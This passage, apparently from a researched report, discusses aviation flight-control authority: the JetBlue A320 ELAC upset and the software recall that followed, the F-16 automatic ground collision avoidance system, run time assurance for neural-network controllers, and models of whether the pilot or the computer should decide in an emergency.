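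Three passengers took up the second possibility in a 2026 lawsuit against JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault across its fleet, in which an ELAC switchover caused a sudden change of pitch. Their lawyers pointed out that French experts had named a switchover, not solar radiation, as the likely cause. But according to the BEA notice, its information came from the American authorities, so this is not an independent French finding. The plaintiffs make their claim about JetBlue's knowledge "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it.

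The evidence for a solar event is also thin. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN aviation agency's Asia and Pacific office, states that solar radiation was elevated at the time, but gives no measurements. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system also produce high-energy particles at cruising altitude, so a bit flip could occur even when the Sun is quiet. Avoiding solar storms would therefore not remove the risk.

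The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January 2026, was more cautious than Airbus had been and did not mention radiation. It relied on Airbus' own assessment in describing the software's design as "a possible contributing factor". Investigators had watched Thales examine the ELACs at its plant in Châtellerault and had sent other components to their manufacturers. A German subsidiary of Northrop Grumman that makes inertial sensors later joined the investigation as a technical adviser, which suggests that investigators were looking at more than the ELACs.

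The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause by December 2026. The strongest evidence, the fault message and the recorder data, points to ELAC 2, but the cause of its failure is still unconfirmed.

### The recall

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, the day after Airbus' alert. It required airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The directive warned that in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural capability. The American version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), added that the aircraft might then be unable to continue safe flight and landing.

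The permitted failure rates help to explain such a severe warning after a loss of 100 feet. If 6,000 aircraft had flown with L104 for a year, at eight hours a day, they would have accumulated about 17.5 million flight hours. One upset in that time is a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fault would have met that limit only if fewer than about one upset in 57 destroyed the aircraft. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but regulators had no evidence that the next upset would be as mild. And if one flipped bit could have caused the worst case, the rule against catastrophic single failures made the design unacceptable however rarely it happened.

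The recall covered about 60% of the A320-family aircraft in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Mechanics could load the old software on most of them, a job that Airbus estimated at three working hours. About 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware, which took longer.

Airlines modified their aircraft quickly. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to modify, and easyJet had finished. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December, while Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled about 90 flights. JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft on the ground on Sunday afternoon. By Monday, 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the modification, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid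 Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

Airbus' first list of aircraft that had to change covered all A320neo-family aircraft with L104, but older models with the software only if they had sharklets (upturned wingtips) or a load alleviation function, which moves control surfaces to reduce the load on the wing. Airbus did not explain this selection, but it suggests that the danger depended partly on the aircraft's structure or on functions linked to it.

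EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, kept the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft. It also allowed later ELAC versions that Airbus approved, so airlines no longer had to stay with L103+. EASA still described the malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

### The protections that L104 added

The recalled software included Airbus' upgrades that keep some protection in alternate law, including the pitch limit, according to its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). The pitch limit has two thresholds, which vary with altitude. One is the steepest nose-up angle the pilot can reach by holding the stick back, and the other is the steepest the aircraft will hold with the stick released.

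Going back to L103+ therefore removed protections that might have helped a crew like that of Air France Flight 447. Regulators accepted this loss to remove a fault that could move the elevator in normal flight. The change also meant that a pilot flying in alternate law might rely on a limit that the aircraft no longer had. Airbus planned to revise the operating documents within a month of each aircraft's modification, and EASA's July directive required airlines to amend their flight manuals.

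In February 2026, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) was still promoting the pitch limit and reported that 20% of the A320 fleet had it. Those aircraft may include some with ELAC E computers and others that the recall did not cover.

These protections might be safe with better-protected data, so the episode doesn't show that they are a bad idea. But an added protection helps only in rare emergencies, while any error in its software can affect every flight.

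### Why an override would offer little help

An override of the kind that Airbus and Boeing disagree about works only if the computer correctly carries out the pilot's stronger command. If the fault is inside the computer, the effect of pulling harder depends on which value is corrupt:

| Corrupt value | Pulling against a hard limit | Pulling against a soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, or the measurement the computer compares with it | The computer may discard part of the command | The pilot can push through |
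| The pilot's command, as stored in the computer | The computer acts on the wrong command | The same |
| The final elevator command | The pull may have no effect | The same |

A soft limit helps only in the first row. The sidestick button that Ron Rogers wanted, which would have allowed extra g, would have the same weakness because its signal would also go through the flight control computers. The A320's load-factor limit might not help either, because the ELAC itself calculates that limit, and a false command that arises later in the calculation could exceed it.

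The pilot would need a way around the faulty computer. An A320 crew can switch off either ELAC with a button on the overhead panel, or use the mechanical trim wheel. The Boeing 777's disconnect switch bypasses all three of its primary flight computers. But JetBlue's upset lasted only four to five seconds, roughly the time manufacturers had assumed pilots needed to recognise a malfunction and respond. Few pilots could have identified the faulty computer and switched it off in that time. Pulling hard on the stick would also have disconnected the autopilot, perhaps just as it was about to correct the aircraft's path.

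Protection against this kind of fault therefore requires an automatic, independent check that can stop a false command before the elevator moves far. Boeing's monitor across the 737 MAX's two flight control computers has the same purpose. A manual override is more useful against faults that last long enough for the crew to identify them, such as the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321.

Another A320 upset, in August 2026, had a different kind of cause. An Air India flight dropped about 300 feet, injuring 24 people on board, according to CNA's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026). Airbus' preliminary analysis found that the aircraft had registered a loss of hydraulic pressure, which briefly left key flight controls unresponsive. Without hydraulic pressure, an actuator cannot carry out a command from either the pilot or the computer, so the upset did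 not come from a conflict over authority between them.

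## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter leaves the pilot in control until almost no time remains to avoid the ground, then takes the controls, pulls the aircraft away and hands control back. Hard and soft limits act at an edge of the flight envelope, regardless of where the ground is. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed Auto GCAS over nearly three decades, and the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

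Warnings had not solved the problem, because a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented may not respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

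### From terrain map to recovery

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a stored digital map of terrain heights. It uses a model of the F-16's performance to continuously predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain ahead, raised by a safety buffer. It intervenes only when the recovery would no longer clear that buffer. The current flight path would be a poor trigger because even a safe dive points at the ground.

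Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system activates. If the predicted recovery path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, the system returns control to the pilot and notifies them.

The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single fixed recovery in advance, and pilots recognise it, although a computer could calculate a better escape for each situation. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who liked the manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.

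### Choosing the last moment

Earlier designs used height above the ground to judge whether an automatic recovery came too early, but Auto GCAS uses time. Its designers defined the time available as zero at the point where an immediate recovery would just scrape the ground. The same number of seconds can correspond to very different heights. An aircraft descending at 100 feet per second covers 150 feet in 1.5 seconds, while the Arizona student, falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, would have covered over 1,300.

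Researchers in 1995 studied how late the system should act by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors. Each pilot pulled up at the limit of their comfort, then rated the timing, the aggressiveness of the recovery and the anxiety it caused. The anxiety ratings helped the researchers tell whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

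The designers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds based on these results. They did not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A pilot who has not pulled up by then has probably lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground.

The 1995 study measured when pilots wanted to recover, not when they lost the ability to. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, interpreted the figure more strongly, describing 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an aware pilot could prevent a crash (Aviation Today, 2018). With one second available, a pilot who was already about to pull up could still succeed, but one who first had to notice a warning, understand it and react probably could not, especially if this took the four seconds that airliner manufacturers had assumed for responding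 to a malfunction.

### Three priorities, in order

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, and their second was not to interfere. Preventing collisions, the purpose of the system, came third.

Under the first priority, a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at an excessive angle of attack, where a hard pull could cause a stall. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. Auto GCAS must also stay inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since false attitude data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hardware and software tests check for such failures. The original MCAS lacked such a safeguard and kept acting on readings from a single faulty vane.

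Because of the second priority, the system does not perform recoveries during landing, and the pilot can turn it off. The pilot can also switch from the normal mode to one for very low flight, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. These concessions protect the mission and help keep the system useful. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

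Under the third priority, the system must act when the predicted recovery path meets the buffered terrain and stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it. Because this priority ranks last, Auto GCAS does not prevent some crashes that a less cautious system might, such as a crash during an approach with the system inhibited.

Letting pilots interrupt an automatic recovery carries a risk, because a disoriented pilot may fight a correct one. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, an early test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on final authority, but extensive testing and discussions with F-22 pilots changed that attitude. The requirements for Auto GCAS still kept a way to interrupt it, which a pilot may need if the terrain map or navigation data are wrong, though an unconscious pilot cannot use it by choice.

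### The record so far

In the latest count, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's older web page gives the same figures, so the total may be out of date. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s.

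These saves are more convincing than a count of warnings would be, because the system engages only when the margin has fallen below 1.5 seconds and the pilot is very close to a crash. Some pilots did contribute to their own rescue. Popular Science describes two who passed out over Nevada, where the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

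Neither Lockheed Martin nor Galaor gave a matching number of crashes that the system failed to prevent, or of recoveries it started needlessly. The widely quoted figure of 98% began as a design goal for the share of past crashes into the ground that the system should have been able to prevent, so it does not supply these numbers. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that high reliability in trials had increased their trust, but calculating a success rate in service would also require the number of failures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2016 the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

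The system's success could also change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who trust the system too much might take more risks, using the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. The 1.5-second margin is based on the assumption that pilots behave as they did before they had the system.

### What changes in an airliner

An airliner cannot use the 5 g pull, which is twice its design load. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA on fitting the system to light aircraft, reports that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. The gentler pull is also easier on passengers who are standing or unbelted, but it has to begin at a higher altitude.

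The formula for height lost in a dive recovery gives a rough idea of the difference. The table assumes 350 knots and adds the height lost in the 1.5 seconds before the pull. Lyons and colleagues found that the same time criterion should suit all aircraft, because the recovery manoeuvre already accounts for their different performance.

| Dive angle | Height at which a 5 g recovery must begin | Height at which a 2 g recovery must begin |
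|---|---|---|
| 10° | About 200 feet | About 320 feet |
| 30° | About 800 feet | About 1,800 feet |
| 60° | About 2,000 feet | About 5,200 feet |

These figures leave out the time needed to roll level and build up the load, so the real heights would be greater. In a shallow descent, the gentler pull needs little extra height. Rising ground that the aircraft cannot outclimb is a harder problem. Designs for less agile aircraft therefore consider three or more escape paths, including turns, and act when the last usable path is about to be lost. LeClair and colleagues report that considering several paths also seems to reduce the load factor an effective system needs.

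In 61 hours of flight tests in a light aircraft, NASA's software avoided the terrain in re-creations of fatal crashes and caused few needless recoveries, though the tests also exposed critical software deficiencies. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of more than 60,000 conditions, in which the system prevented a collision 98.5% of the time. But when the researchers replayed position data from more than 8,000 real flights, they found that the software would have commanded a needless recovery on over 30% of them, mostly near airports.

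That amounts to at least 0.8 needless recoveries per flight hour. LeClair and colleagues proposed a limit of 0.1, even for continuous low flying in mountains. Landing is the main difficulty, because every normal flight ends by descending to the ground. Suppressing the system near runways would prevent many false activations, but it would also remove protection when aircraft must fly close to terrain.

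A false activation can also cause a crash. LeClair and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as evidence that regulators must consider the collisions a safety system might create as well as those it prevents. They compare the two with a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's design + failed recoveries + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system

A ratio above 1 means that the system causes more collisions than it prevents. Suppose a fleet would have 100 terrain collisions over some number of flight hours without the system. The system is inhibited in 20 of them, prevents 98.5% of the other 80 and causes three new ones. The ratio is about 0.24, a large improvement. Now suppose a safer fleet would have only two collisions in the same number of hours. With the same error rates, the system still causes three new ones, and the ratio is about 1.7. Airliners already have effective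 terrain warnings and two pilots, so a system good enough for light aircraft could make airliners less safe.

LeClair and colleagues would allow a false activation that creates a collision risk once per 100,000 flight hours en route and once per 10,000 hours near airports. They took these rates from FAA guidance on the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which issues instructions to airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The comparison supports some tolerance for error in a system that saves lives. But one reason to demand a lower rate on airliners is that Auto GCAS moves the controls itself, whereas a pilot normally carries out a traffic instruction.

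Automatic last-moment recovery is harder to apply to stalls than to ground collisions. Terrain is fixed and mapped, but the critical angle of attack varies, and the vanes that measure the angle of attack can freeze. To save Air France Flight 447 at the last moment, a system would have had to predict how much height a deeply stalled A330 needed to recover, without valid airspeed data.

A false recovery by Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up, usually away from danger, while one by stall protection pushes the nose down. LeClair and colleagues consider a false stall recovery caused by an iced pitot probe potentially more severe than a false terrain recovery. A system that waits until the last moment is therefore a better model for terrain protection in airliners than for the stall protection at issue in most of the Airbus and Boeing cases.

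### Run time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run time assurance, a design in which a simple, verified safety mechanism supervises a primary controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a pilot or complex software. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands. If those commands would lead to danger, a backup controller replaces or modifies them.

The monitor needs a stricter test than whether the aircraft is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but a collision is inevitable. A car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, can stop in time only if

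v² ≤ 2ad

A car traveling at about 100 mph needs about 330 feet to stop with braking of 1 g. The states from which the car can stop before hitting an obstacle form the safe set, and the backup must take over before the car leaves it. For an aircraft over mountains, engineers may be unable to write down the boundary of this set. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) instead simulates its recovery maneuver from the aircraft's current state and checks whether the resulting path clears the terrain.

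One type of run time assurance switches completely to the backup controller, as Auto GCAS does. Another type filters commands, choosing the safe command closest to the primary controller's. An Airbus hard limit resembles a filter because it carries out as much of the pilot's command as the limit allows. Filtering is smoother than switching but needs more computation.

Engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, but the mechanism's guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and correct sensor data.

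### A neural network as the primary controller

This arrangement appeals to engineers who want to fly aircraft with neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to verify in advance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) notes that proving an autonomous controller safe by testing alone could take hundreds of billions of hours. It analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader.

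A filter would keep the wingman from hitting the leader or leaving the test area. A separate monitor would confine the wingman to part of its flight envelope, and could switch off both the network and the filter. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time. Because the network, filter, monitor and safety pilot could each affect control of the aircraft, the pilot would need to know which of them was active. If the monitor tripped, for example, the pilot would lose both the network and the automatic collision avoidance at once.

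In the analysis, a control action is potentially unsafe if someone gives it in the wrong context, omits it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong length of time. A safety pilot could make several of these errors by misunderstanding who was in control. Taking over halfway through an avoidance turn might undo it, while waiting for a filter that had already shut down might leave too little time to turn.

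A filter also makes it harder to keep the pilot informed. Auto GCAS can announce when its recovery starts and ends, and the pilot will probably notice the 5 g pull anyway. A filter may alter the network's commands slightly and often, so its designers have to decide which changes are large enough to report, since reporting every change could distract the pilot from the other aircraft.

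## Arguments and models for who should decide when seconds remain

Pilots and computers can both misjudge an emergency, and with seconds left there may be no time to find out which of them is wrong. Some researchers have argued for who should have authority based on the pilot's legal responsibility, while others have calculated which way of assigning authority leads to the smallest expected loss.

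### Authority follows responsibility

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings (1991) made an influential case for leaving final authority with the pilot. He reasoned from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and needs the authority to fulfil it. He concluded that pilots must take an active part in the flight and have enough information to do so. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The pilot and the automation must each have information about what the other is trying to do.

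A hard limit conflicts with the premise because it puts designers "in the position of ultimate command" while the pilot remains responsible. Billings preferred soft limits, such as those on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. He advised designers to have "truly compelling reasons" before removing a pilot's power to exceed normal limits. He also warned against "insubordinate" automation that can make a difficult situation worse. One example was an engine controller that cut an overspeeding engine to idle even if the other engines were not working, and pilots could not lock it out.

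Billings acknowledged that emergencies that take an aircraft beyond its normal limits are so rare that evidence for either philosophy is hard to obtain. He cited a wide-body crew that banked abruptly to 50° to avoid a collision, but the A320's hard limit is 67° and would not have prevented that turn. He also mentioned several flights on which pilots exceeded the legal load limits and nearly always recovered, though the aircraft were damaged. As with China Airlines Flight 006, these recoveries don't prove that the crews needed such high g.

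Holding pilots responsible also doesn't give them more time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that it may be unwise to blame operators who had too little time to act just because they held all the authority. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the law holds the pilot in command responsible however much automation is in use, so it may blame such a pilot anyway. That is a good reason to reconsider the law, but it doesn't show that the pilot would make the better decision.

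Billings also thought automation should monitor pilots, since people fail in unpredictable ways too. He described the A320's limits as one way to make a system tolerate errors. John Lauber and Ron Rogers, who later took opposite sides over hard limits, both helped with drafts of his report.

### When nobody can react in time

The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki developed the argument for giving the computer authority by studying take-offs. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) considers an alert of an engine failure as the aircraft accelerates along the runway. Before take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed, V1, below which they should stop and from which they should continue. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, assess the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the thrust levers.

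Inagaki's model allows for a false alert and for a pilot who misreads the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. He compared the expected losses once the alert has sounded and proved that neither full automation nor permanent pilot authority is always best. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

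The words "engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret them. Inagaki proposed also displaying "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as allowing authority to pass between the person and the computer did. In *Principles and Practice of Aviation Psychology*, Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) draw from his model the general rule that automation should have control when a human cannot respond effectively within the time available.

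Billings's history of automation contains a warning about this rule. Some propeller aircraft had systems that detected a loss of thrust and turned the failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, which reduced drag just after take-off. These systems gave critical help when they worked, but several accidents followed when they shut down healthy engines. Inagaki's model can account for such errors if engineers can estimate how often they occur and how much harm they do.

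The result is also harder to apply in flight. During take-off, the crew has two options and knows the decision speed, V1, in advance. A pilot who disagrees with a stall protection has no equivalent of V1 and may not know how much time is left.

### Authority that moves

Inagaki's solution is a form of adaptive automation, in which control passes between people and machines as conditions change. He describes it with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and a colleague developed. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves its suggestion. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki considers the human the final authority only up to level 5. He places automatic ground collision avoidance at level 6, because a pilot who responds to the warning keeps control. An Airbus hard limit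 offers no veto, so it would probably belong at level 7 or above.

Either the pilot or the computer has to decide when control should pass between them. William Rouse, an early researcher in the field, pointed out that people who most need help may have the least attention to spare for requesting it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, participants managed several tasks more efficiently if they decided for themselves when to automate one of them. In another, letting the computer decide worked better when the workload could change abruptly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation when they needed it. An unexpected upset resembles the conditions that favoured the computer, though these experiments used general laboratory tasks.

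Transferring authority between pilot and automation can create confusion about who has it. When researchers switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. Designers can reduce this problem by making transfers rare and easy to recognise. A University of Illinois page, *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, describes a prototype in which the pilot flies while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. Most airliners reverse these roles, so the pilot has to take over from the automation at short notice.

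People may also accept some transfers of authority more easily than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. The system in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might accept a fallible one even less.

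Inagaki suggests that automation could help pilots in an emergency without blocking them. In the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew applied maximum thrust to avoid the terrain but left the speed brakes extended. He argues that the computer could have retracted them, since a pilot would hardly ever want maximum thrust and speed brakes at once. The computer would then have had authority over the speed brakes while supporting the crew's attempt to climb.

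### Four choices inside final authority

A designer who gives a function final authority still has to decide what may trigger it, how strongly and for how long it may act, and how quickly someone can stop it.

| Function | What starts it | Strength | Duration | How the pilot can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 angle-of-attack protection | A measured angle above a threshold | Can lower the nose against a full pull on the stick | While the measured angle stays too high | Switch off two air data units |
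| Boeing 777 stall protection | Speed below a set minimum | Makes the column heavier | While the speed stays low | Pull harder |
| Original MCAS | A high reading from one vane | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer movement per command, repeated as far as the stop | No limit | Trim switch for five seconds, or cutout switches |
| Revised MCAS | A high reading, with both vanes in agreement | Up to 2.5° in total per event | One activation per event | Trim switch or cutout switches, with enough column control left to fly |
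| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | A predicted recovery path too close to terrain | A 5 g pull | Until the aircraft will clear the ground | Interrupt the recovery |

Boeing made MCAS much safer by changing its trigger, strength and duration, although a computer can still move the stabilizer without asking the pilot.

The action that stops an automated function should be one a pilot is likely to take. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot unintentionally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from a landing. Inagaki explains that the pilot knew the mode was active but tried to continue the descent without following the procedure to cancel it. Pushing on the controls did not cancel the mode. Instead, the autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb.

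### Putting a price on each error

Inagaki and Sheridan used probability to compare a warning, a soft limit and a hard limit for a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. In their model, the computer detects the manoeuvre with probability *a* and recognises the danger with probability *u*. If the two detections are independent, a hard limit prevents the accident with probability *au*. A warning or soft limit works only if the driver also gives way, which has probability *b*, so the chance of preventing the accident falls to *aub*.

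Warnings, soft limits and hard limits are equally likely to intervene when the lane is clear. The driver can ignore a false warning or push through a false soft limit, but a false hard limit blocks a safe manoeuvre. Choosing between the designs therefore requires assigning a value to each kind of harm.

A simple rule for aircraft can include those values. Suppose the pilot is pulling the nose up while the protection is pushing it down. Let *q* be the chance that the protection is acting on false data, given this disagreement. Let *F* be the loss if a false intervention goes ahead, and *S* the loss if the pilot suppresses a correct one. The expected losses are:

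Hard limit: *qF*

No protection: (1 − *q*)*S*

The hard limit is better if *qF* is smaller than (1 − *q*)*S*.

A soft limit, or any override that works in time, brings in the pilot's judgement. Let *p* be the chance that the pilot correctly works out whether to override within the time left. A loss then occurs only if the pilot gets this wrong:

Soft limit: (1 − *p*) × [*qF* + (1 − *q*)*S*]

In the example below, an aircraft is close enough to the ground that either error would destroy it, so *F* and *S* are both 100. The numbers are illustrative, and the smallest loss in each row is in bold.

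| Situation | *q* | *p* | Hard limit | Soft limit | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree, 3 seconds left | 0.1 | 0.60 | **10** | 40 | 90 |
| Sensors agree, 1 minute left | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | **5** | 90 |
| Sensors disagree, 3 seconds left | 0.7 | 0.60 | 70 | 40 | **30** |
| Sensors disagree, 1 minute left | 0.7 | 0.95 | 70 | **5** | 30 |

The hard limit is best when the data are good and there is almost no time. The pilot's judgement is worth having when there is a minute to diagnose the problem, whether or not the sensors agree. If the sensors disagree and only seconds remain, the computers should withdraw the protection automatically, because a pilot who is right 60% of the time does worse than a rule that always switches the protection off. The A330 follows a similar principle when conflicting airspeeds put it into alternate law.

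Changing the size of a loss can also change which option is best. If the aircraft in the third row is high enough to recover from a false pitch-down, so that *F* is only 20 while *S* remains 100, the hard limit has an expected loss of 14, compared with 17.6 for the soft limit and 30 for no protection. The hard limit is then the best option, even though it is probably acting on false data.

*q* can be high even when sensors rarely fail. If false activations happen once in ten million flight hours, and pilots resist correct activations equally often, half of all disagreements involve a false activation. Better training could prevent some real stalls and so raise *q* without any change in the sensors. Safe crews therefore have more reason than crews who often fly too slowly to doubt a protection that suddenly opposes them.

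The four design choices affect different parts of this calculation. Requiring stronger evidence before a function starts lowers *q*, and limiting its strength and duration lowers *F*. Giving the pilot a quick and obvious way to stop the function raises *p*, because it leaves the pilot more time to think.

The rule assumes that the pilot judges true and false interventions equally well, but a pilot who always pulls against the nose-down movement will override true interventions as well as false ones. For that pilot, a soft limit is no better than no protection. The rule also assumes that an override reaches the control surfaces, which may not happen if the fault is inside the flight control computer.

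### How surprise affects judgement

*p* is probably lower when an event surprises the pilot. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested 20 airline pilots who averaged almost 7,000 flight hours. The pilots first practised eight recoveries in a simulator. They repeated the last one until they could push the nose down fast enough to avoid another stall warning, which took two or three attempts on average.

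Each pilot then faced the same stall under two conditions, whose order varied. In one, the researchers had told the pilot that a stall would happen at a landmark. In the other, they said the next exercise was about spatial disorientation, and they had the pilot look down at a motion-sickness scale just as the stall began. A simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In the first three seconds, the simulator also moved the trim to almost half its maximum nose-up setting.

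The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised the procedure in the same session. The researchers checked whether the pilots disconnected the autothrottle first, lowered the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs, avoided further stall warnings, and used nose-down trim. Looking away from the instruments may account for some of the difference, but real emergencies can also begin when a pilot is looking away.

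None of the pilots noticed the trim change, even when they knew a stall was coming. The simulator's trim wheels were silent, so the result may not apply fully to a 737, but it adds to the doubt about Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise a false MCAS command. Because the stall was real and a working protection would have been right to intervene, the experiment supports automatic protection when the data are good. It did not measure how well pilots can identify a false intervention.

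Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and they need mental effort to resolve it before they can choose the right procedure. Startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. Landman and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation surprised pilots fairly often, usually without consequences. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) drew on interviews, accident reports and a simulator experiment, and found that some pilots in critical situations reacted ineffectively or failed to react in time.

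According to SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex*, true startle is rare, and there is no known documented case of both pilots being similarly startled at once. It usually seems to affect the pilot who is flying, so the other pilot may be better placed to judge what is happening, but needs to know what the flying pilot is doing with the controls. Billings noted that the A320's two sidesticks do not move together, so neither pilot can feel the other's inputs.

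Training may also help. The Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM, working for EASA, developed a simple technique for crews to use after a surprise, and put 40 KLM pilots through a training session that would fit into an airline's normal programme. Consciously applying a technique takes time, so this one is more likely to help with frozen vanes than with a five-second pitch-down.

### Limits that pilots can feel

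An active sidestick contains motors that change how heavy the stick feels during flight. Near a limit, it can push back or vibrate like a 777's control column, but it is smaller. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, connected one to a simulated F-16 with protection for angle of attack, load factor and bank. Their software converts the load factor limit into the angle of attack that would produce it at the current speed, then uses the lower of that angle and the angle-of-attack limit, so the pilot faces one pitch limit instead of two.

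Two active sticks can also be linked, which would restore the shared feel that Billings found missing on the A320. A pilot opposing a false protection might recognise sooner that the computers were limiting the command. If the sensor data were false, the stick would give the wrong cue, but the pilot would still feel it resisting.

The force of a soft limit is difficult to choose because it should be high enough to stop a startled pilot from breaking through by accident, but low enough for a determined one to overcome. The stick in this study could produce at most 27 pounds, while the first officer of Lion Air 610 pulled the column with up to 93 pounds. People can apply less force to a small stick than to a column, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a frightened pilot might easily push through such a limit. The motors can also lock the stick in place on command,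 so designers would have to guard against it locking by mistake. The published results are from preliminary tests of the stick and simulator, and do not establish that pilots make better decisions with this stick.

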